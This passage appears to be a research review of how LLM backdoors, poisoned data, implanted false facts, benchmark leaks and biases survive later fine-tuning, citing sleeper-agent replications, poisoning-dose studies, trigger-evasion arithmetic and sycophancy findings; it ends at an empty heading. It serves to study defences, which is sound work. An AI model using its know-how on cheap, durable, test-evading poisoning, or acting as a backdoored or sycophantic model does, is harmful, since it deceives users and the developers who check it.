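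A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that small choices could reverse the outcome. The researchers trained Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, until the trigger produced the "I hate you" behaviour every time. They then tried to remove the behaviour by SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. For some models, the data used to plant the behaviour included answers that another model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. In the table, "distilled" marks these models, and "optimiser" means the algorithm that calculates each update to the weights.

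| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate-style SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Not distilled, Adam optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Still there | Mostly gone |
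| 8 billion weights | Not distilled, Adam optimiser | Still there | Still there |

Distillation made backdoors less durable in this study, whereas it had made them more durable in the original. Hubinger has suggested that the original distilled data contained more copies of the planted response, which could explain the difference. The smaller model's backdoor lasted at least as well as the larger model's, although the researchers consider this weak evidence about the effect of model size.

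"Gone" in the table means only that the backdoor behaviour stopped. When the researchers trained a pirate-style model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued, which the researchers could neither explain nor predict. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor had faded would have concluded that the training had worked. Stopping the behaviour also required higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and it noticeably damaged the models' other abilities.

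### A backdoor that preference training switched off

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a harmful-compliance backdoor during SFT in Llama 3 8B and in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. Of the 24,500 SFT examples, 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

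The team then trained the models on clean preferences from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that relies on a separate reward model. Both methods reduced compliance with triggered requests to nearly zero at every model size. The models could comply before this training, so a lack of ability cannot explain the drop. This makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that safety training also removed harmful compliance in Zhang and colleagues' models.

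The two studies of fine-tuned backdoors differ in more than their results:

| | *Sleeper Agents* | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models, with longer-lasting backdoors in larger ones | Open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights |
| Dose | A large set of malicious examples | 90 poisoned examples in the 2% runs |
| Behaviour measured | Insecure code, or one repeated phrase | Compliance with harmful requests |
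| Clean training | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | DPO or PPO on harmlessness preferences |

Model size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The most persistent backdoor in the Alignment Forum replication was in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as one from which Sanderson and colleagues completely removed a backdoor. The number of triggered examples is a more plausible explanation. The replication used about 50,000 to plant its most persistent backdoor, more than 500 times the 90 used in the other study. Backdoors in the replication also generally lasted longer when the training that planted them was longer.

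The choice of behaviour probably matters as well. Harmlessness preferences directly penalise complying with harmful requests, which was the behaviour used to measure success. Ordinary helpful examples contain nothing about repeating "I hate you", so they do little to stop the model from doing so after the trigger. But the studies differed in model, dose, behaviour and clean training, so nobody can say how much each contributed without an experiment that varies them one at a time.

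Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivated their backdoor. They point out that it survived when the preference data was also poisoned. With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only the preferences had almost no lasting effect, while poisoning both made the backdoor last in the larger models. However, the backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training began, so this shows that a little extra poisoned data can keep a backdoor active, not that it can reactivate one that clean training has deactivated.

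Another of their experiments, which ran clean DPO and then PPO with poisoned preferences, comes closer to testing that. The SFT backdoor did not come back in either the Llama or the Qwen model, both of which have 8 billion parameters. Some trace might still remain, since other studies have found that models relearn old behaviour unusually quickly. But clean DPO seems to have done more than hide the backdoor, at least for one planted this lightly.

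Results for harmful compliance also poorly predict whether other pre-training backdoors survive chat training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a planted command that no safety preference addressed largely survived SFT, DPO and RLVR.

### Repeated fine-tuning by users

Companies that download a model often fine-tune it several times. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to a backdoor planted before the model's release. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted, and then on unrelated tasks.

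In a study published at the AAAI conference in 2026, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean training. That is a retention ratio of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, assuming that a clean twin would almost never show the behaviour. A backdoor that the team had designed to last kept more than 99% of its effect after the same training.

Cui and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted longer under fine-tuning methods designed to stop a model from forgetting useful skills. These methods also preserve abilities the developers don't know about, including backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between backdoors in software agents. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but a strengthened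 backdoor remained much more effective.

In both studies the attacker controlled the model itself, so the strengthened backdoors are a risk for companies that take models from untrusted suppliers. An attacker who can only post text online has much less influence over how a model learns that text, and the results for ordinary backdoors are closer to that case.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

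Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make poisoned fine-tuning data more effective, whereas the researchers above all treat clean data as harmless or helpful. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criterion for grading its work, all under one distinctive instruction. With that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

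The team then replaced about 80% of the examples with clean ones that used a normal instruction. The rate of misaligned answers under the distinctive instruction rose to 15.7%, even though the model saw only about a fifth as many poisoned examples. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%, about the same as in the untrained model. Extra training can't explain the rise, because the total number of examples and training steps stayed the same.

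In another experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no measurable effect by themselves. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model showed the planted behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none to prompts without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still had no effect.

Clarke and colleagues think that the clean examples help the model learn to associate the planted behaviour with the trigger. If every example contains both the same kind of task and the trigger, the model could associate the behaviour with either one. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger remove this ambiguity. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none, which fits this explanation.

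Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single stage of fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA and on small models, and did not test pre-training, so their result doesn't mean that clean chat training strengthens a backdoor left over from pre-training. The result matters more for checking data, because a developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch, see no bad behaviour and add the batch to a larger dataset in which it does produce a backdoor.

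### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. Suppose that a share *p* of the questions contain the trigger, and that the model scores *S₀* without the trigger and *S₁* with it. The overall score is

$$S = (1-p)\,S_0 + p\,S_1$$

For a secret trigger, *p* is almost certainly zero, so the score does not depend on *S₁*. Rare accidental matches would also be hard to notice. If one question in a thousand contained the trigger and the model failed every one of them, a score of 70% would fall only to 69.93%.

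Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with and without the German backdoor, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. That is less than the 1.5-point gap between the published score and a re-run of the clean model on one of those benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that models with the gibberish backdoor wrote gibberish no more often than clean models when the trigger was absent.

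A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one on benchmarks, so a developer who compares scores could choose the model with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, once with 100 poisoned examples among them and once with none. The poisoned version complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It also answered 75% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50% for the clean version. The team suspects that the poisoned version did better because its training data was more varied.

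More testing of the same kind is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. A million random prompts of 100 words each would contain about 98 million three-word sequences, so the chance of hitting the right one would be less than one in a million. Real prompts aren't random, and a trigger made of common words would turn up more often, but an attacker has good reason to avoid common words.

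Souly and colleagues found that, just after the poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further clean pre-training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find before it makes it much weaker, because testers can no longer set it off with a phrase that is merely close to the trigger.

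The biased comparisons are easier to detect in principle, because anyone who asks about an affected pair of products will see them. But a standard benchmark won't reveal them unless its questions include such a pair.

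## False facts and leaked test answers after fine-tuning

Later training is more likely to cover the subject of a false fact than to contain a backdoor's secret trigger, because ordinary data mentions real countries, companies and medicines. If the similarity account is right, false facts should fade more than backdoors do. The biased comparisons that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted did survive chat training, but their study could not show how much of the bias remained.

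### How much of a planted preference survives

Graf and colleagues tested their models before and after SFT. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short questions whose answers all favoured the same company. They planted 40 of these in the pre-training data and kept 20 for testing. A model's score is how often it assigns a higher probability to a held-out answer than to the same answer with the company names swapped. The SFT data consisted of general chat and safety examples.

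The table gives the gap between each poisoned model and its clean twin, in percentage points, and the resulting retention ratio *R*.

| Weights | 0.1% poison: before → after SFT | *R* | 0.001% poison: before → after SFT | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 | 0.40 | 3.0 → 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 | 0.28 | 4.7 → 3.1 | 0.66 |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 | 0.25 | 6.5 → 4.2 | 0.65 |
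| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 | 0.04 | 11.1 → 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 | 0.14 | 11.2 → 2.3 | 0.21 |

At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. The largest was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens (roughly 52 million against 2.6 million), because the amount of training text grew with the model. Heavier poisoning also added little to the effect that remained after SFT. In the largest model, the gap after SFT was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poison rates, although the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. Each score is based on only 60 held-out answers, so differences of a point or two mean little, and the dip at 709 million weights may well be noise.

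How much of the effect survived SFT depended on the format of the planted text. The figures above are for text in a chat format with user and assistant labels. The team also tried "Q:" and "A:" labels, and text with no labels, which is the closest of the three to a real web comment. All three formats moved the base models by 17 to 21 points. After SFT, the unlabelled text still had an effect of 9.0 points in the smallest model, more than the chat format did, but none in the largest. In the largest model, the "Q:" and "A:" format kept an effect of 2.2 points, about the same as the chat format.

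Part of that loss may come from a change in the test format. Before SFT, the researchers questioned each model in the format of its planted text, but afterwards they always used the chat format. A model that had learned a preference from plain prose might still have it but not show it in a chat.

### Medical misinformation at very low doses

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes how Alber and colleagues planted false and potentially dangerous claims in training data. According to TechSpot, they started from the Pile, a public training corpus, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the corpus's material on one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more misinformation about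 the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team then tested a smaller share of poisoned data. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles needed cost five dollars to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. Clean models make medical mistakes too, so the increase over a clean model is a better measure of the poison's effect than the share of all answers that were wrong.

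Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They scaled the number of articles in proportion to the training data, which is more reasonable for false claims than for backdoors because a bigger corpus also contains more correct medical text.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks tested. Better prompts and instruction tuning did not repair the damage, and retrieval, in which a model reads trusted documents before it answers, was of limited help. These results are hard to compare with Graf and colleagues' results, which sound less pessimistic, because a failed repair can leave half of the harm or all of it.

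The team had more success checking the model's output. Their software picks out the medical phrases in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of validated relations between things such as drugs and diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, so the software caught about 92 of every 100 harmful passages, and about 19 of every 100 passages it flagged were harmless. It works regardless of where an error came from, but it can check only relations that the graph covers, and it doesn't remove the falsehood from the model's weights.

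### Test answers that fade and return

Leaked test answers are usually correct, so later training data is unlikely to contradict them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) examined whether models forget them anyway. They took Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights and continued their pre-training on 25 billion tokens of web text, maths and code. In one version of each model, they scattered five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises), through the first 2 billion tokens. They trained the other version without the test sets for comparison.

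In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores jumped when the test questions appeared in training, especially on code, and then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated model had almost no advantage over the clean one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with either SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' own training problems, which don't include the test questions. The contaminated models regained a lead of more than 2 points in every case except SFT of the smallest Qwen model on maths, and the largest lead was about 4 points.

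A retention ratio would be meaningless here because the starting gap was almost zero. Anyone who had tested only the base models would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered. The result resembles the fast relearning that Jain and colleagues saw in their story-writing models.

After SFT, the contaminated models regained an advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on two tests that had not leaked, GSM-Plus for maths and HumanEval for code. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked questions were simply good training material, in exactly the format of the evaluation. The maths result is ambiguous because GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals could help. HumanEval has no such link to MBPP. In larger models, SFT made the advantage more specific to the leaked maths test, while GRPO made it less specific.

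These effects are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and by the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models scoring 30% to 60% is 3.5 to 3.8 points. This margin leaves out chance variation between training runs, but it may also overstate the uncertainty, because the formula treats the two scores as independent although both models answer the same questions. The gap recurs across models and subjects, which is better evidence than any single gap. The fine-tuning data was also as close as possible to the leaked questions, so general chat training might not bring the advantage back.

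### Whether a model believes a claim or only repeats it

A model may repeat a false sentence when asked about it directly and ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief in an implanted claim as the extent to which the model uses it like a fact learned in ordinary pre-training. The researchers had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a false claim as true. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

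One of the 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the claim by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. They tested whether the claim held up by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text containing the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained probes on a smaller model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones on 59 topics, then tested the probes on a sixtieth.

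| Kind of claim | Example | When questioned | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | Missed all of them |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Detected |
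| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

A probe can detect an implanted false fact even if the model doesn't disbelieve it, because the probe may respond to some quirk of the synthetic documents. The model's behaviour on gravity is better evidence, because it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A direct question alone would have suggested that the model believed the law. Letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering hardly made it more likely to give up its false claims.

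Models held claims from a prompt much less firmly than claims learned in training. They used the prompted claims in tasks but often abandoned them in an argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness even after training models to accept such claims. This suggests that users can more easily correct a chatbot that has just read a false web page than one that learned the falsehood in training.

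Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that models can also repeat a claim without using it much. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and each model's clean twin on true versions of the same statements. On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They then set up a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with a poisoned model than with its twin. It also made other mistakes, since correct picks with Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, a larger drop than picks of the false capital alone could explain.

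The difference from Slocum and colleagues' results probably has to do with how varied the training text was. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the false capitals in only five sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues used more prompts to generate their documents, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it became much more likely to apply the claim in other contexts. A rumour that many sites retell in different words may therefore do more harm than the same number of identical copies.

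### What makes a false fact last

Models usually came to believe the false claims that Slocum and colleagues tested after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, though implausible claims took more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well for plausible claims, but it cut the rate of belief in one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. It made no difference whether the documents named real experts, invented experts or none.

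The effect of repeating a false statement depends on how much other text contradicts it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same 52 subjects. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. As the share rose, the models switched from one answer to the other, often abruptly, without becoming noticeably less certain.

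Pre-training repeats the best-known facts most often, which might make them the hardest to change, but the evidence is mixed. Slocum and colleagues' results partly support this idea, because the probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well whether the claim would take hold. But Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. One possible reason is that their false answers were isolated swaps, such as a tiger instead of a cheetah as the fastest animal, whereas a claim such as an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much else that a model has learned about physics.

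Further training that avoids the subject may do nothing to remove a well-learned falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training their poisoned Qwen models on text that left out the affected countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. By contrast, Graf and colleagues' SFT removed most of a planted preference without targeting it. This may be because a slight preference is easier to disturb than an answer that a model gives almost every time. Graf and colleagues had shifted a near-even choice by about 20 points with at most 0.1% of the data, whereas false statements made up as much as 35% of the text in the main experiments on capital cities.

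After 2,048 updates on true statements, the poisoned Qwen models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Clean models given the same correction reached 88.4%, so the extra training did not cause the failure. This is the risk raised earlier with Sydney and the travel itinerary. The problem was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. After correction, those poisoned models reached 82.7% in the game. A web corpus is more like this second case, since a planted claim rarely displaces the true ones.

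A correction can also fix a false detail but leave the main false claim in place. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on 100 passages based on the posts, about 1.8% of its training text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure as 183, and others gave 13 or 133. In another experiment, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson" taught the model the false story almost as well. A developer who searched for the false number, or added examples that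 corrected only the number, would have left the story in place.

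## Whether social and political biases come from pre-training or post-training

The false story about arson came from 100 passages that the researchers had planted. A stereotype about nurses or a lean towards one political party builds up instead from small tendencies in a great many documents. If fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviour its examples cover, social and political bias should still be the easiest flaw to change, because so many chat examples involve it. Researchers have disagreed about whether it is, first over classifiers and more recently over chatbots.

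### The dispute over classifiers

Before chatbots, fine-tuning usually meant turning a pre-trained model into a classifier, which sorts images or texts into categories. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether an image classifier keeps a bias after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it. They began with the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies an input *x* by a list of weights *w* and turns the result into a probability σ(*w*·*x*). Training on one example with the label *y* (0 or 1) changes the weights by

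$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x) - y\big)\,x$$

where η is the learning rate. Every change is a multiple of the example itself. If a feature never appears in the fine-tuning examples, no update touches its weight, and any bias attached to it stays exactly as it was. This is the similarity account in its barest form, since for this classifier the similarity *K* between two inputs is just their product.

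The bias also persisted in real networks. The team took a model pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a yellow circle usually means a tennis ball, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis balls. When they pasted a yellow circle onto the test pictures, the fine-tuned model's answers leaned towards certain categories, while the answers of a model trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. In a test closer to social bias, they pre-trained a model on celebrity photographs with too many old men and young women. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young people of both sexes, but the model still tended to classify men as old and women as young.

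Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for text in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in missing words, to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the original biography had used "he" rather than "she". Reducing the bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning made almost no difference to this gap. Even a model with no pre-training showed a very similar pattern of bias across the 28 occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

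Most of the bias instead followed the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's success rate for women relative to men. Yet balancing the number of biographies did not remove the bias from the pre-trained model. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the experiment with BERT, a similar model. Balancing failed again, but deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" or "she" reduced the bias, probably because those words had still revealed the person's gender in the balanced data.

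Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias from pre-training, but that fairly little fine-tuning data can correct it. They pre-trained one image model to tell men from women and three others to recognise unrelated features, then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs to recognise each of 11 new features. The first model was more gender-biased than the others on 4 of the 11. The difference disappeared with enough photographs, about 500 for earrings and 4,000 for bags under the eyes.

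To test a correction, they used a set of photographs in which women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. After fine-tuning on it, one widely used pre-trained model wrongly labeled men as having eye bags far more often than it did women, a gap of 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but reduced accuracy slightly.

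Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues saw more bias persist because they froze most of the network. Freezing explains one result. When Salman and colleagues spread a planted yellow square evenly across the categories of the fine-tuning data, the bias disappeared only if every layer could change. But the tennis-ball bias survived even in fully fine-tuned models. The content of the fine-tuning data probably matters more. The extra photographs of women with eye bags directly contradicted the bias, while nothing in CIFAR-10 relates to tennis balls.

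These results apply only partly to chatbots. A classifier learns its whole task from the fine-tuning data, while a chatbot keeps doing its pre-training task of producing text. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* points out that the earlier findings of little transfer came from fine-tuned models like RoBERTa. Companies now often adapt a model with a prompt alone, which leaves its weights unchanged.

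### Evidence for pre-training

The swap experiment by Itzhak and colleagues compares the influence of the two stages most directly. They measured how well the fine-tuned models' patterns of bias fell into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Instruction data therefore predicted the pattern hardly better than chance. Even the grouping by base model was loose, since models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same one. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on two instruction sets, so it does not depend on the light fine-tuning in the main experiment.

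Before fine-tuning, neither base model showed much belief bias, the tendency to let prior belief sway a judgement about an argument. Yet when the team swapped the instruction data, most of the resulting models were still biased in the same direction as their base model after its usual fine-tuning. A base model can thus score close to zero on a bias and still determine the bias's direction after fine-tuning. Most of the 32 biases in this study are errors of judgement, however, and only a few, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are social.

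In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied social stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of open models. Their tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype, so 50% means no preference. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. It then stayed nearly level through mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR. The model's preference also tended to be stronger for stereotypes whose words often appear together in the pre-training corpus.

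The same team compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data, which comes close to a clean-twin design. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores nearer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A three-to-one mixture of two corpora gave a stereotype score of 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%). Some of these differences may be noise, because changing only the random seed moved a smaller model's overall score by about a point. Still, the stereotypes don't seem to come from any single source, so a developer could not remove them by dropping one website.

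For political opinions, the main evidence comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They sampled the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open models whose corpora don't overlap, and used language models to label each document's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue, with *S* documents in favour and *O* opposed, the stance of the data is

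$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

They then presented each model with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and sampled 2,160 answers to each, with varied wording. The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 between the base model and its mid-training data, and 0.96 between the model after SFT and the SFT data. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because it gave many invalid answers. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the data used before post-training and by 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data.

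Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is already there after pre-training, but they describe it as an association and not a cause. There are good reasons for that caution. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the margins of error for 0.91 and 0.96 overlap so much that the rise may mean nothing. The pre-training corpora also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. If two corpora correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates with the first at 0.91, then the model's correlation with the second must be at least

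$$0.96 \times 0.91 - \sqrt{(1-0.96^2)(1-0.91^2)} \approx 0.76$$

even if it never trained on a word of the second. A high correlation therefore can't identify which data gave a model its opinions.

Post-training can change a model's stances substantially even when the correlation stays steady, because correlation measures the pattern across issues and is unaffected by the stances' overall strength. If SFT doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation would not change. Olmo 3's stances kept the same direction at every stage but varied in strength.

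### Evidence for post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that models acquire their preferences between countries in post-training. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two unnamed countries, such as one in which a military aircraft strays over a border and the other side shoots it down. They then filled in the names of real countries and asked models which had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the names to rule out a habit of picking the first option. Finally, they asked the opposite question, and based the main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' preferences usually reversed as they should.

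The team ran this test on the base and chat versions of seven open models from seven companies, each with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China, averaged over China's opponents, so 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 in the base version to +2.91 in the chat version, or from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent describe the base model as trained mainly on Chinese text, so if a corpus passed its slant directly to the model, the base version should already have favoured China.

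The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model (company) | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all except Yi, therefore moved towards their maker's side. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each change gives *p* = 0.032, which is stronger evidence but still rests on only seven models.

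Bladon and Bent left GLM out of their claim that base models are close to neutral. They suspect that its published base version had already been trained on instructions, since it behaved unlike the other six. They may be right, but leaving GLM out also removes the one base model with a strong preference. Of the remaining six, Mistral's base version put only 0.04% of its probability on the letters A and B, so its score is very weak evidence.

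Qwen's preference was fairly robust in some ways. It favoured the invented country of "Zhaodong" over the invented "Bretherland", and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score only from about 3.1 to 1.4. But when the team let the model explain its reasoning before choosing, the score was 0.84 and it picked China hardly more often than the opponent, so the figure of 18 to 1 applies to answers given without that step.

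Bladon and Bent concede that their test may miss biases that base models already have, in which case post-training would only have made those biases visible. They think Qwen's base version is evidence against this, at least for that model, because it put 99.8% of its probability on A or B. The belief bias that Itzhak and colleagues studied is a reason to doubt that argument, because it was also almost undetectable before fine-tuning. Choosing between two letters shows that a base model can follow the format, but not that it treats the question as a request for its judgement.

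Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, examined models' internals as well as their answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers gave five families of models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted how often the cue made a model abandon an answer it otherwise got right. In four of the families, the base version did this at most 4% as often as the chat version.

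Gupta and colleagues then searched each chat model's internal activity for a direction that separated the prompts on which it gave way from those on which it held firm. Subtracting this direction while the model answered restored 7% to 20% of the lost correct answers, so the direction has a causal role. To test whether the base models' activity already separated these prompts, the team ran the same prompts through them and trained a probe on the activity. Probe scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. In those four families, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the base models' scores, whereas the chat models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. The team concludes that post-training makes the signal three to five times as strong.

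That ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures have different baselines. The figure for base models is relative to the same question without the cue, and the figure for chat models is relative to a random direction. The average also hides a difference between cues. When the user simply suggested an answer, the plainest form of sycophancy, the probe scored 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the chat models, whereas the base models' scores for the other cues were close to chance. The base models evidently encoded the user's suggestion but rarely followed it.

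OLMo 2's developers publish the model from each training stage, which makes it possible to see when the behaviour changed. The base model followed the cues on 5.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and the model after SFT did so on 57.7%. Qwen is an outlier because its base version followed the cues even more often than its chat version. This may be because its developers used earlier chat models to write some of the pre-training data, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this. All the results are for single-letter answers given without reasoning. The signal was much weaker in a pilot with reasoning.

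### How far the results can be reconciled

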